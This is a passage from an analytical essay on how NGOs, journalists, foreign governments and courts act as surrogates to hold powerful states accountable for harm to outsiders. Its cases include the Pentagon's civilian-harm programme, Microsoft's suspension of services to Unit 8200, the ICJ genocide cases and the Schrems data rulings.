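Campaigners could threaten Chentex's sales. The US military has no customers, but it depends on Congress for money and for the laws that govern it, so campaigners against civilian casualties have had to work through legislators.

NGOs and journalists first had to show that civilians had been killed. Airwars, a British organisation, compiles reports of civilian deaths from local media and other public sources, and submits cases to the armed forces responsible. In 2021 it estimated that American operations in seven countries had killed more than 20,000 civilians, a figure cited in Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report Revealing Violations*. By late 2021 the US-led coalition had acknowledged roughly 1,400 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, where Airwars estimated at least 8,000.

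Airwars could show that the military's count of civilian casualties was probably too low. *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), an investigation led by the journalist Azmat Khan for The New York Times, helped to explain how officials had arrived at that count. The newspaper sued to obtain more than 1,300 confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, and Khan visited many of the places that had been bombed. She found that the military had often relied on poor intelligence before a strike and had seldom interviewed survivors afterwards. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

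Policy changed after the Times investigation, although no court or legislature punished anyone as a result. Congress had already required a civilian-casualty policy in a 2018 law. In January 2022, a few weeks after the investigation appeared, the defense secretary ordered a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan. The final plan, published that August, had 11 objectives and 133 actions (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026). It called for staff at the regional commands to map where civilians were before an attack, and for investigations of reported deaths afterwards. By the end of 2024, more than 160 people were doing this work.

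The Just Security article, written by an employee of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, attributes the plan to damning press reports and pressure from NGOs. These probably do explain its timing. But the plan also drew on nine official studies, the earliest from 2013, and many officers already wanted it for reasons of their own. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, later wrote that the programme "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal".

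Pete Hegseth cut the programme after he became defense secretary in 2025, despite commanders' support for it. He first asked 11 commands how to cut it. Nine chose the mildest option offered, a 65 per cent cut in staff, and two rejected any cut, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Hegseth cut the staff further, from just under 200 people to about two dozen. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, Central Command had one of its 16 specialists left.

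Ismay and Khan had reported in March 2025 that Hegseth was moving to close the programme's two main offices, and described what officials told the staff (*Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*). One of the offices, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, formally survived because a statute requires it. The Intercept (2026) reported that its staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, and that the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian harm and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Before the cuts, the database had been on track to start operating that October.

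The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon had not fully carried out any of the 11 objectives and might not be complying with the policy Congress required. Just Security calls this a finding that the Pentagon was breaking the law, which is stronger than the inspector general's wording. The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying.

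Congress had stopped Hegseth from abolishing the programme, but it had not made him run it properly. It provided $11.6 million for 2026, although the Pentagon had earlier estimated that the plan needed $72.8 million. Hearings achieved a little more. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on Iranian schools and hospitals, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that it had not. Five days later he told a House committee that his team had spent the weekend checking, and that only the strike on the Minab school matched an American attack. A weekend was too little time to investigate so many reports thoroughly, but Central Command might not have checked them at all if Gillibrand had not asked.

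The cuts also made it harder for outside information to reach the military. NGOs can still publish what they know, but nobody in the chain of command has to read it. When Airwars tried to submit casualty reports to Southern Command, which directs the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, the command replied that it had no infrastructure to handle them, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

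The Pentagon still counts civilian deaths, and in August 2026 it acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians the year before. That figure excluded everyone killed in the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The counted deaths came from the air campaign in Yemen, most of them from two strikes. Unlike the bin Ali Jabers, these victims' families at least have an official admission that American forces killed civilians.

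Survivors have received very little money. The files Khan obtained recorded fewer than a dozen condolence payments. Congress had authorised up to $3 million a year for such payments, but the Pentagon reported making none in 2020. The 2022 plan might have spared civilians in later wars, but it did not compensate those the newspaper had written about.

The programme may now be partly recovering. After the Minab strike, 11 senators wrote to Hegseth about the cuts, and in April 2026 the under secretary proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, whose tasks would include investigations and payments to those harmed. One defense official told ProPublica that without the commanders the programme would be "dead". By August Hegseth had not restored the programme.

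The evidence that public shaming changes how powerful states behave is mixed. Press exposure helped produce the Pentagon's programme in 2022, but three years later a defense secretary who did not mind the criticism dismantled most of it.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Armed forces also depend on suppliers, and a supplier that worries about its reputation may give in to pressure when the government does not. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Much of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

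The Palestinians concerned had no contract with Microsoft and no means of learning where Israel stored their calls. The journalists supplied that information, and they could judge Microsoft by its own terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after an earlier review, the company had said that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza. Within days of the August report, it hired a law firm to conduct another review. It was also facing protests by some of its employees.

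On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting. The evidence concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services. Smith said the company had reviewed business records but not the customer's content. Microsoft therefore confirmed that the ministry had used these services, but not that the stored files were intercepted calls or that anyone had used them to choose targets.

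The sanction was just as limited. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for one unit within the ministry and kept its other Israeli contracts, including cybersecurity work. The Guardian described this as the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. The result, which took seven weeks, was still considerable for journalists with no power over Israel.

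Unit 8200's conduct may have changed much less. The Guardian's sources said that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, well before Microsoft cut it off, and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. If the sources were right, the unit kept the recordings because publication gave it time to move them, and the sanction caused it only some trouble and expense.

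Microsoft withdrew its services to enforce its own terms. It did not make restoring them conditional on ending the surveillance or on meeting any obligation to the people surveilled. It did not announce that the recordings would be deleted or that anyone would be compensated, and it did not offer to tell Palestinians whether the recordings included their calls.

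## Foreign governments and courts as surrogates

Unlike most NGOs and journalists, governments and courts can punish a power-wielder themselves. A judge can order compensation or send an official to prison, and a government can freeze a foreign state's money.

A lawsuit on behalf of foreigners needs four things before it can penalise the power-wielder. The claimant must have standing, a recognised right to bring that particular claim. The court must have jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the defendant and the dispute. The claimant also needs evidence, much of which the accused state may hold. Finally, somebody must be able and willing to enforce the judgment. The bin Ali Jabers' American lawsuit ended before the judges looked at any evidence. A case that The Gambia brought over the treatment of the Rohingya in Myanmar got much further.

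### The Gambia's case against Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of massacres, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Myanmar has long denied most Rohingya citizenship, so they were outsiders in their own country and had no other state to take up their case. They could not sue at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague, because it hears only disputes between states.

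The Gambia, a small West African country, sued Myanmar in November 2019 under the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty that obliges its members to prevent and punish genocide. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 states, backed the case. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), The Gambia was the first country without a direct connection to the alleged crimes to use the convention in this way.

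Myanmar objected that The Gambia had no standing. Under the older rule of diplomatic protection, a state takes up the claims of its own nationals, and none of the victims were Gambian. Myanmar argued that Bangladesh, which had taken in the refugees, was the natural claimant. But Bangladesh had opted out of Article IX of the convention, the clause that lets members take one another to the ICJ, and Myanmar claimed that this barred less affected states as well, which would have left no state able to sue.

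The International Court of Justice (2022) rejected the objection by 15 votes to one. It relied on its 1951 advisory opinion, which held that members of the convention have no individual interests in it, only a common interest in preventing genocide. The court concluded that each member owes its obligations to all the others (*erga omnes partes*, Latin for "towards all the parties"). Any member may therefore sue another for a breach, even if it has suffered no special harm and none of the victims are its nationals. The court added that the victims of genocide are often nationals of the accused state, so a stricter rule would often leave nobody able to bring a claim.

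This is close to Rubenstein's argument that somebody else must act when accountability holders cannot. In law, however, The Gambia was enforcing its own right. The Rohingya had not given it that right and could not take it away, so they would have had no legal way to object if The Gambia had dropped the case.

Other bodies had gathered much of the evidence. A UN fact-finding mission published reports in 2018 and 2019, and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), another UN body, supplied 40 witness statements and some analytical reports. It shared only material whose sources had consented. The judges gave considerable weight to the statements and to six of the nine analytical reports, according to the IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*.

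Intent was the hardest point to prove. A state commits genocide only if it intends to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part, and judges can infer that intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. In 2007 the court had found that Serbia failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it. On 19 November 2026 it found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first such finding against any state. The majority held that a wish to punish the population could not fully explain the violence. They also held that genocidal intent can exist alongside a military aim, as Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) explained.

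The court ordered Myanmar to prosecute suspects, let the Rohingya return safely and compensate them. It left the amount for a later phase and gave Myanmar two years to report on its progress. It also held that The Gambia could claim reparations on the victims' behalf.

The Rohingya have gained little in practice so far. In January 2020 the court issued an interim order to prevent genocidal acts and preserve evidence, and it has now found that Myanmar breached the requirement to preserve evidence. Human Rights Watch reports that the military still commits war crimes and apartheid against the Rohingya. A week after the judgment, President Min Aung Hlaing, who was in charge of the 2017 operation, told his cabinet that Myanmar would not comply with requirements it considered "inappropriate" (Associated Press' *Myanmar vows to defy ‘inappropriate’ measures in Rohingya genocide ruling* (2026)).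 He could not arrange a safe return for the Rohingya alone, because the Arakan Army, a rebel force that also persecutes them, now controls most of Rakhine.

A state that wins at the ICJ can ask the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment. Human Rights Watch notes that the Council has never used this power. China and Russia, which support Myanmar's government, could veto any measure, and the Associated Press thought the United States might do so too.

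Individual governments can act without the Council. Within days Britain formally recognised the genocide, expelled Myanmar's defence attaché, imposed sanctions on five senior officers and announced plans to restrict aviation fuel supplies, according to HeadTopics' *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing says junta will not fully comply*.

Some survivors value the finding in itself. Murshid Alam, who was 12 when soldiers drove him from his home, told CNN that the Rohingya had been hearing that their history was a tragedy, and now a court had called it a crime (Regan, in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority*). The bin Ali Jabers had asked American judges for a similar declaration.

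### South Africa's case against Israel

South Africa did the same in December 2023, when it accused Israel of committing genocide against Palestinians in Gaza. Israel denies this and says it is defending itself against Hamas and other armed groups after the attack of 7 October 2023.

The case has so far produced only provisional measures, which are temporary orders to protect the rights in dispute until the final judgment. To order them, the judges need only find that they appear to have jurisdiction, that the rights claimed are plausible and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. They issued three sets between January and May 2024, without deciding whether Israel had committed genocide.

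The measures require Israel to ensure that its forces commit no genocidal acts, let aid through unhindered and admit UN investigators. They are binding, but according to The Citizen's *ICJ sets new deadlines for SA-Israel genocide in Gaza case*, they have done little to stop the attacks or get aid into Gaza. Rights groups say Israel has not fully complied, as allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reported, while Israel says it made great efforts to facilitate aid.

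Israel filed its written defence in March 2026, more than seven months after the original deadline, and disputed the court's jurisdiction. South Africa's reply is due in November 2027 and Israel's answer in May 2029, a timetable over which Palestinians in Gaza have no control. In the Myanmar case, the judgment came almost two years after the last written submission. At that pace, a judgment on Gaza would come in 2031. Israel's foreign ministry mocked South Africa for asking for 18 months to reply after claiming the case was urgent. South Africa's presidency answered that a second round of pleadings is normal and that South Africa now also has to address Israel's objections to jurisdiction.

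South Africa could also impose a sanction of its own by ending its coal sales to Israel. In *Gaza genocide*, an article about a new South African submission to the court, Frykberg (2026) reported that analysts called these sales hypocritical.

### States that have not consented

The *erga omnes partes* doctrine gives other states standing but does not give the ICJ jurisdiction, which depends on the defendant's consent. The United States and China both excluded Article IX when they joined the Genocide Convention, so no state can use that clause to sue either of them. The United States has nevertheless applied to intervene on Israel's side in South Africa's case. The judges may refuse, since they rejected an American intervention at an early stage of Ukraine's case against Russia because of the same exclusion (Daily Maverick, *Don’t hold your breath*, 2026).

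A surrogate can instead sue a state that helps the main offender. Nicaragua has accused Germany at the ICJ of "facilitating genocide" in Gaza by supporting Israel. In September 2026 Germany asked the judges to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

Cases against helpers face another obstacle, because the ICJ will not decide a dispute if it would first have to judge a state that is not a party to the case. Portugal lost for this reason in 1995. It had sued Australia over its treaty with Indonesia on seabed resources off East Timor, a former Portuguese colony that Indonesia had occupied. The court agreed that every state must respect the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. But it could not rule against Australia without first ruling on Indonesia's conduct, and Indonesia had not consented.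 The same rule could protect an ally that lends its bases to a dominant state.

### Sanctions outside court

Governments can do much to one another without a court's permission. When Britain expelled the attaché, this was retorsion, the legal term for an unfriendly but lawful act. Cutting off voluntary aid is another example.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a legal obligation, such as one under an aviation treaty, but is lawful because it answers an earlier breach by the target. The state taking it may not use force, must keep it proportionate and must stop once the target complies. This last condition makes countermeasures fit surrogate accountability better than retorsion, which a government can keep up for as long as it likes.

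States agree that an injured state may take countermeasures, but they dispute whether a third state may do so for victims elsewhere. The International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that codifies international law, left the question open in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 48, any state may demand that another stop breaching an obligation owed to all. Article 54 adds that such a state may take "lawful measures", but does not specify whether these include countermeasures. In its commentary, the commission described the practice of third-state countermeasures as sparse and confined to a small number of states.

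Some of that practice concerned airlines. In 1986 the United States withdrew South African Airways' landing rights because of apartheid, without the notice that an aviation agreement required. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslavia's airline over the repression in Kosovo, without the year's notice that its agreement with Yugoslavia required. The British government said that President Slobodan Milošević had forfeited the right, on moral and political grounds, to insist on the notice because of his human rights record. This sounds more like an excuse for breaking the agreement than a claim of legal right, so it is weak evidence that Britain thought third states had such a right.

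The legal scholar Martin Dawidowicz later collected many more examples of third-party countermeasures and concluded that states have a right to take them. A much larger example followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, but Russia kept fighting for years afterwards. Because Ukraine was the injured state, those who think the freeze breached Russia's immunity but was still lawful usually have to defend it as a third-party countermeasure.

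Supporters argue that when a veto blocks the Security Council, obligations owed to everyone would otherwise go unenforced. Opponents reply that each government would be judge in its own case, and that strong states would use human rights as a pretext to coerce weak ones. Even if the supporters are correct about the law, the right is most useful to states with economic weight. The Gambia could suspend a treaty with the United States over a drone strike, but the loss would be far too small to change American policy.

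### Trying foreign officials

Criminal courts mostly try crimes committed in their own country or involving its nationals. Under universal jurisdiction, they may also try a few grave crimes, including torture, genocide and crimes against humanity, wherever they happened and whoever the victims were. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz, Germany, sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence colonel, to life in prison for crimes against humanity at a detention centre in Damascus. Syrian survivors testified, some with support from NGOs.

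The court could try Raslan because he had moved to Germany. Officials who stay at home are much safer from prosecution, and the most senior ones have immunity while in office. The ICJ confirmed this immunity in 2002, when the Democratic Republic of Congo challenged a Belgian arrest warrant for its foreign minister. Belgium had issued the warrant under a broad universal jurisdiction law that it later repealed.

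Prosecutors can also decline to act. In 2006 NGOs filed a complaint in Germany against Donald Rumsfeld, the outgoing US defense secretary, on behalf of former prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Guantanamo. In 2007 the German federal prosecutor refused to open an investigation, partly because Rumsfeld was not in Germany.

Italian courts convicted American officials for a crime committed in Milan, which fell under the courts' ordinary jurisdiction. In February 2003, CIA officers, with Italian help, seized Hassan Mustafa Osama Nasr in the street. Nasr, known as Abu Omar, was an Egyptian cleric to whom Italy had granted refugee status. The CIA flew him to Egypt, where, by his account, interrogators tortured him.

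Milan's prosecutors could trace the kidnappers through mobile phone and hotel records, so they did not need American cooperation for their evidence. Italian law also allowed them to try the defendants in their absence. In November 2009 a judge convicted 22 CIA employees and an American air force colonel, and awarded Abu Omar €1 million and his wife €500,000. Italy's highest criminal court upheld those convictions in 2012. An appeals court convicted three more Americans the next year, although the first judge had thought that diplomatic immunity protected them.

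The Italian government was the main obstacle to enforcement. Successive justice ministers did not pass on the prosecutors' extradition requests, and Italian presidents pardoned some of the Americans or shortened their sentences. Italy eventually sought the arrest of Robert Lady, the CIA's former chief in Milan. Panama detained him in 2013 but soon let him fly to the United States. None of the 26 Americans served a sentence in an Italian prison.

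Italian governments also invoked state secrecy, which ended the case against senior Italian intelligence officers. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy over its use of state secrecy and its part in the abduction, and awarded Abu Omar €70,000. The court had no jurisdiction over the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

The Milan judges acted for an outsider, because Abu Omar was not an American citizen and could not hold the CIA to account himself. But they were also upholding Italian law in Italy, and the prosecutors had their own grievance, because Italian police had been investigating him for terrorism when the CIA took him. If the CIA had seized him in Yemen, an Italian court would probably have had no case to hear.

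### Ramstein and the duty to protect

The Yemenis who sued over the Ramstein air base, with help from ECCHR and Reprieve, wanted Germany to make sure that the United States did not use the base for unlawful strikes, rather than to punish anyone. In 2019 an appeals court in Münster ruled partly in their favor. It ordered the government to check whether strikes that relied on Ramstein were lawful and, if necessary, press the United States to comply with international law. The Federal Administrative Court reversed this the next year, holding that the government had done enough by consulting the Americans.

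In its 2025 judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court went further in principle than the administrative judges. It recognised a general duty towards foreigners abroad that covers human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law. This becomes a specific duty to act under two conditions: the danger must have a sufficient connection to German state authority, and there must be a serious risk that the other state is systematically violating the international law that protects life.

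The claim would have failed even with a closer link to Ramstein, because the Yemenis did not meet the second condition. The judges asked whether the American targeting criteria were legally defensible, and they gave the German government considerable latitude in assessing this. An American interpretation that most lawyers reject might still pass this test.

The requirement that violations be systematic is also hard for a single family to meet, because one unlawful strike would not prove a pattern. The relatives would need to know how the United States chooses its targets across many strikes, which it keeps largely secret. A later claimant with leaked targeting rules, or with evidence of closer German involvement, might do better, but a German court could still order only Germany to act.

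### American surveillance and European data

European judges have had more success where they controlled something that American companies wanted. Under European Union law, companies may freely send personal data to a country outside the Union only if the European Commission has found that the country protects the data adequately. American technology companies depend on such transfers.

In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained to Ireland's data regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. The Irish courts referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, which struck down the first transfer agreement, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. In both cases the judges found that American surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress, according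 to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Foreign protection must be essentially equivalent to Europe's, but it need not be identical.

American companies bore most of the cost. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to transfer data after the second judgment. The companies and both governments wanted a new agreement. In October 2022 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court to examine foreigners' complaints. The Commission approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Foreign judges had thus helped to change the rules for American intelligence agencies, which the bin Ali Jabers could not do in American courts.

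Philippe Latombe, a French politician, thought these changes were too weak and asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's approval. The Commission argued he had no standing, but the judges decided the case on its merits anyway and ruled against him in September 2025, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* noted. He appealed to the Court of Justice that October.

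*Case C-703/25 P* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out his grounds, which concern how far the new safeguards bind the American executive. He argues that the review court is not independent, because of the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges, and that it is not a tribunal established by law. He also argues that American agencies should need prior authorisation to collect data in bulk, and objects that the president can secretly update the list of permitted purposes. The United States is a party to the case.

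In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The European Commission had relied on that agency's independence when it approved the framework. In July the EU's data protection board asked the European Commission to examine the consequences, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. Schrems announced a new lawsuit the same month (Rath, *Datentransfers in die USA*, 2026). European and American officials said in November that they did not think the litigation threatened the framework, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. The framework was still in force on 1 December, according to Advokatfirman Delphi's *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026).

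The sanction is therefore weaker than it appears from the two Schrems judgments. The Court of Justice can annul an agreement, but the Commission can approve another, and a new challenge takes years. Safe Harbor lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield four.

The European judges are surrogates only in a limited sense. People in Europe are outsiders to the American government, but the judges belong to the legal system those people live under, so they act much like a home state defending its residents. EU law protects anyone whose data leaves the Union, whatever their nationality, so it covers a Yemeni refugee in Berlin but not a relative who stayed in Khashamir. The executive order's limits on surveillance formally apply to foreigners everywhere. But a villager in Yemen cannot bring a complaint under them, because only people from countries the United States has designated, including EU members,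 can do so.

### When a dominant state loses

In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States, which had already withdrawn from the proceedings, refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the case without having received the compensation. Nicaragua was acting for itself, but a surrogate trying to enforce such a judgment would have faced the same veto.

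The ICJ's order could work only if the United States obeyed it, whereas the Schrems judgments bound companies and regulators in Europe, which could stop the data transfers without American agreement.

The Abu Omar and Ramstein cases fell between these two. Italy could have pursued the extraditions, and Germany could have restricted the use of the base, without waiting for the United States to accept a foreign judgment. Either step would have meant a quarrel with a powerful ally, which probably explains why neither government took it. The Milan judges could convict the kidnappers but could not make a minister send an extradition request. The German judges largely left it to their government to assess American conduct, and the Yemeni relatives can no more vote in German elections than in American ones.

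## Whose interests surrogates track

Unlike the Yemeni relatives, most people harmed by a foreign state never find an organisation or a court willing to take up their complaint. The surrogates of those who do may ask for something they do not want. Surrogates can fail to track people's interests and wishes in either way. An NGO might fight for exactly what its chosen village wants but overlook the villages that were hit worst, or it might choose the worst-hit village and press for a remedy that makes life there harder.

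### Amnesty's choice of countries

Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, tested what predicted how much Amnesty International published each year about abuses in each of 148 countries from 1986 to 2000. They coded 10,075 background reports, written mainly for specialists, and 3,208 press releases. They also drew on 68 interviews with staff at Amnesty and Human Rights Watch.

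Amnesty published more on countries where abuse was more severe. The researchers measured severity on a five-point scale of political terror, which covers torture, arbitrary detention and killings by the state. Their estimates imply that, with other factors held constant, one more point on the scale was associated with about 25 per cent more background reports and 80 per cent more press releases. Amnesty also published more on countries where war had killed a larger share of the population.

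But Amnesty's output also depended on factors other than severity. At the same level of abuse, it tended to issue about a third more press releases on a country with an economy ten times larger. It also issued more press releases when *The Economist* and *Newsweek* gave a country's abuses more coverage. It wrote more background reports on countries that received more American military aid, though this result depended on the statistical method. Amnesty also tended to keep writing about the countries it had written about the year before.

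Of the ten countries with the deadliest wars in those years, only Rwanda was among the ten that Amnesty covered most in either background reports or press releases. Sudan, where by the researchers' figures war directly killed more than 1.2 million people, was on neither list, and neither were Afghanistan and Somalia. Turkey had the most background reports (394) and the United States the most press releases (136). Counting titles is a crude way to measure attention, since one long investigation may do more for victims than a dozen press releases. The count also left out Amnesty's urgent appeals for individuals.

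Amnesty staff defended some of these choices. Several argued that powerful countries set an example, so abuses there lower the standard for everyone. Others wanted to show critics in poorer countries that Amnesty judged the West by the same rules. One manager said the group raised money by reporting on high-profile countries and spent part of it on less visible ones.

Other staff were uneasy about the media's influence. One complained that Amnesty had done less work on Afghanistan once Western journalists left. Ron and colleagues found that influence also ran the other way, with press releases leading to more coverage. But in 1993 and 1994 Amnesty began publishing more press releases and fewer background reports because internal critics wanted it to address issues in the public eye. Rodgers (2009), in *When do opportunities become trade-offs for social movement organizations?*, found that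 both Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had adapted their structures and campaigns to what the global media wanted.

Amnesty wrote more about rich and prominent states, but the study counted abuses inside each country. The American total therefore reflects matters such as the death penalty and the treatment of prisoners and migrants. We can't tell from it whether a family bombed by the United States in Yemen was more likely to get Amnesty's help than a family bombed by a weaker state.

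### Competing for patrons

Victims also try to attract surrogates, and some are much better at it than others. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), the political scientist Clifford Bob compared movements that won foreign support with others that did not. His two main cases are the Zapatistas in Mexico and the Ogoni, a small ethnic group in Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta. Many more groups ask NGOs for help than the NGOs have the money and staff to support. Support therefore tends to go to "the savviest, not the neediest". That phrase comes from a summary, also titled *The Marketing of Rebellion*, by the SSRC, the research council that had funded Bob as a fellow.

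Ogoni leaders first wanted political autonomy and a larger share of the oil revenue. When the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa took these demands abroad in the early 1990s, the large NGOs he approached showed little interest. He and his colleagues then put more emphasis on the pollution caused by Shell and other oil companies, and environmental groups took up the cause. Human rights organisations joined as the Nigerian government's repression worsened. The Ogoni did care about the pollution, but environmental groups had little reason to press the original demand for autonomy.

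The Zapatistas succeeded partly because they had a gifted spokesman, Subcomandante Marcos, and a message about globalisation that foreigners could relate to their own politics. The Popular Revolutionary Army, a Mexican rebel group that appeared two years later, attracted far less sympathy abroad. These comparisons make Bob's argument plausible, but with so few cases it is hard to separate skill in marketing from other differences. For instance, the Popular Revolutionary Army's more conventional guerrilla violence may have put NGOs off however well the group presented itself.

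One result on Amnesty is weak evidence against Bob's argument. Ron and colleagues expected Amnesty to publish more on countries with more NGOs, because local groups could bring abuses to its attention, but they found no such effect. The evidence is weak because the Ogoni needed only a few people who knew how to interest a London office in a remote district, and a country can have hundreds of registered NGOs without anyone who knows how to do that.

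Competition also makes it hard for a surrogate to learn what people want. A community that knows an NGO works on pollution will talk to it about pollution. The NGO can then truthfully report that its demands came from the community, even though the community chose them with the NGO in mind.

### Punishing for one's own group

Surrogates may also favour victims who resemble them. The economists Helen Bernhard, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in 2006 with members of two clans in Papua New Guinea that were not hostile to each other. *Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, describes the design. One player received 10 kina, a good day's wages, and decided how much to give to a second player, who had no say. A third player, in effect a surrogate for the second, received 5 kina and could spend one or two kina to punish the first, who lost three for each one spent.

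The researchers varied which players shared a clan. Third players punished most heavily when the recipient belonged to their clan and the stingy player did not. They punished somewhat less when all three came from the same clan, and much less when the recipient came from the other clan. Punishment therefore depended heavily on the recipient's clan, whichever clan the stingy player came from. Third players still spent some of their own money to punish unfairness towards recipients from the other clan.

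Outsiders also depended more on the threat of punishment. The researchers estimated that 57 per cent of the average gift would have been made without that threat when the first two players shared a clan, but only 20 per cent when they came from different clans. People thus treated outsiders decently mostly because someone might punish them, but third players were less willing to punish on an outsider's behalf.

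Applying this directly to NGOs and courts would be rash, because the stakes were small and the third players had not chosen human rights work as a career. The experiment also had only two clans, so no third player could be unrelated to both of the others, as a British NGO is when it takes up a Yemeni's complaint against the United States. Still, the pattern also appears in world politics. The states that backed The Gambia's case for the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people, were the members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

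### Governments and their allies

Alliances as well as sympathies affect how governments criticize other states. Under the UN's Universal Periodic Review, member states comment on each other's human rights records every few years. The political scientists Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied these comments in *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018) and found that governments go easier on their strategic partners. They also found that states are more likely to accept criticism from a partner, so the governments most likely to be listened to are also the most reluctant to criticize.

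Penalties follow a similar pattern. In a 2013 study of foreign aid, the political scientist Richard Nielsen found that donors were more likely to cut aid to a repressive government if they had no close political ties to it, if its abuses harmed the donors themselves, or if the abuses were widely publicised. The last condition makes the media's preferences more important, because a massacre that gets little coverage may attract neither an NGO campaign nor government sanctions.

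For people harmed by a dominant state, alliances probably matter more than publicity. The Abu Omar abduction was famous in Italy, but Italian ministers still held back the extradition requests. A great power's victims may have to rely on its rivals, which have an interest in publicising its abuses but may drop the subject in exchange for something else.

### The campaign against conflict minerals

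Surrogates can choose a cause well and still make the wrong demand. In 2010, few places deserved outside attention more than eastern Congo, which had more than a dozen armed groups and about 1.7 million displaced people. Armed men, including government soldiers, were present permanently or regularly at roughly half of the small mines where people dig by hand for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. They taxed miners illegally, forced some to work and looted nearby communities.

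In 2009 Senator Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, introduced a bill on Congolese minerals with two Democrats, Dick Durbin and Russ Feingold. Representative Jim McDermott, another Democrat, sponsored a version in the House. The requirement that ENOUGH and Global Witness had campaigned for became law in July 2010 as Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mostly about banks. The section made companies listed on American stock markets report on their use of the four minerals from Congo or its neighbours. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those markets, issued the detailed rule in 2012, and the first reports were due in 2014.

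The campaigners argued that armed groups bought weapons with money from minerals, so cutting off the money would weaken them. Some specialists already doubted the remedy. In *Trading Conflict for Development* (2009), Nicholas Garrett and Harrison Mitchell recommended reforming the trade rather than cutting it off, because so many people made their living from it. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) cites an estimate that up to 16 per cent of Congo's population depends on mining by hand.

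Most published objections came after Congress voted, but some came while the SEC could still have changed its rule. David Aronson's article *How Congress Devastated Congo* (The New York Times, August 2011) described miners who had lost their income. It quoted Eric Kajemba, the head of a Congolese civil society group, who asked whom the advocacy groups were speaking for if not the people of eastern Congo. The political scientist Laura Seay warned in early 2012 that the poverty caused by a boycott could worsen the violence. Seventy academics and experts wrote in an open letter in September 2014 that the campaign "fundamentally misunderstands the relationship between minerals and conflict". They argued that minerals helped sustain the fighting but were not its root cause, and that armed groups had other sources of income.

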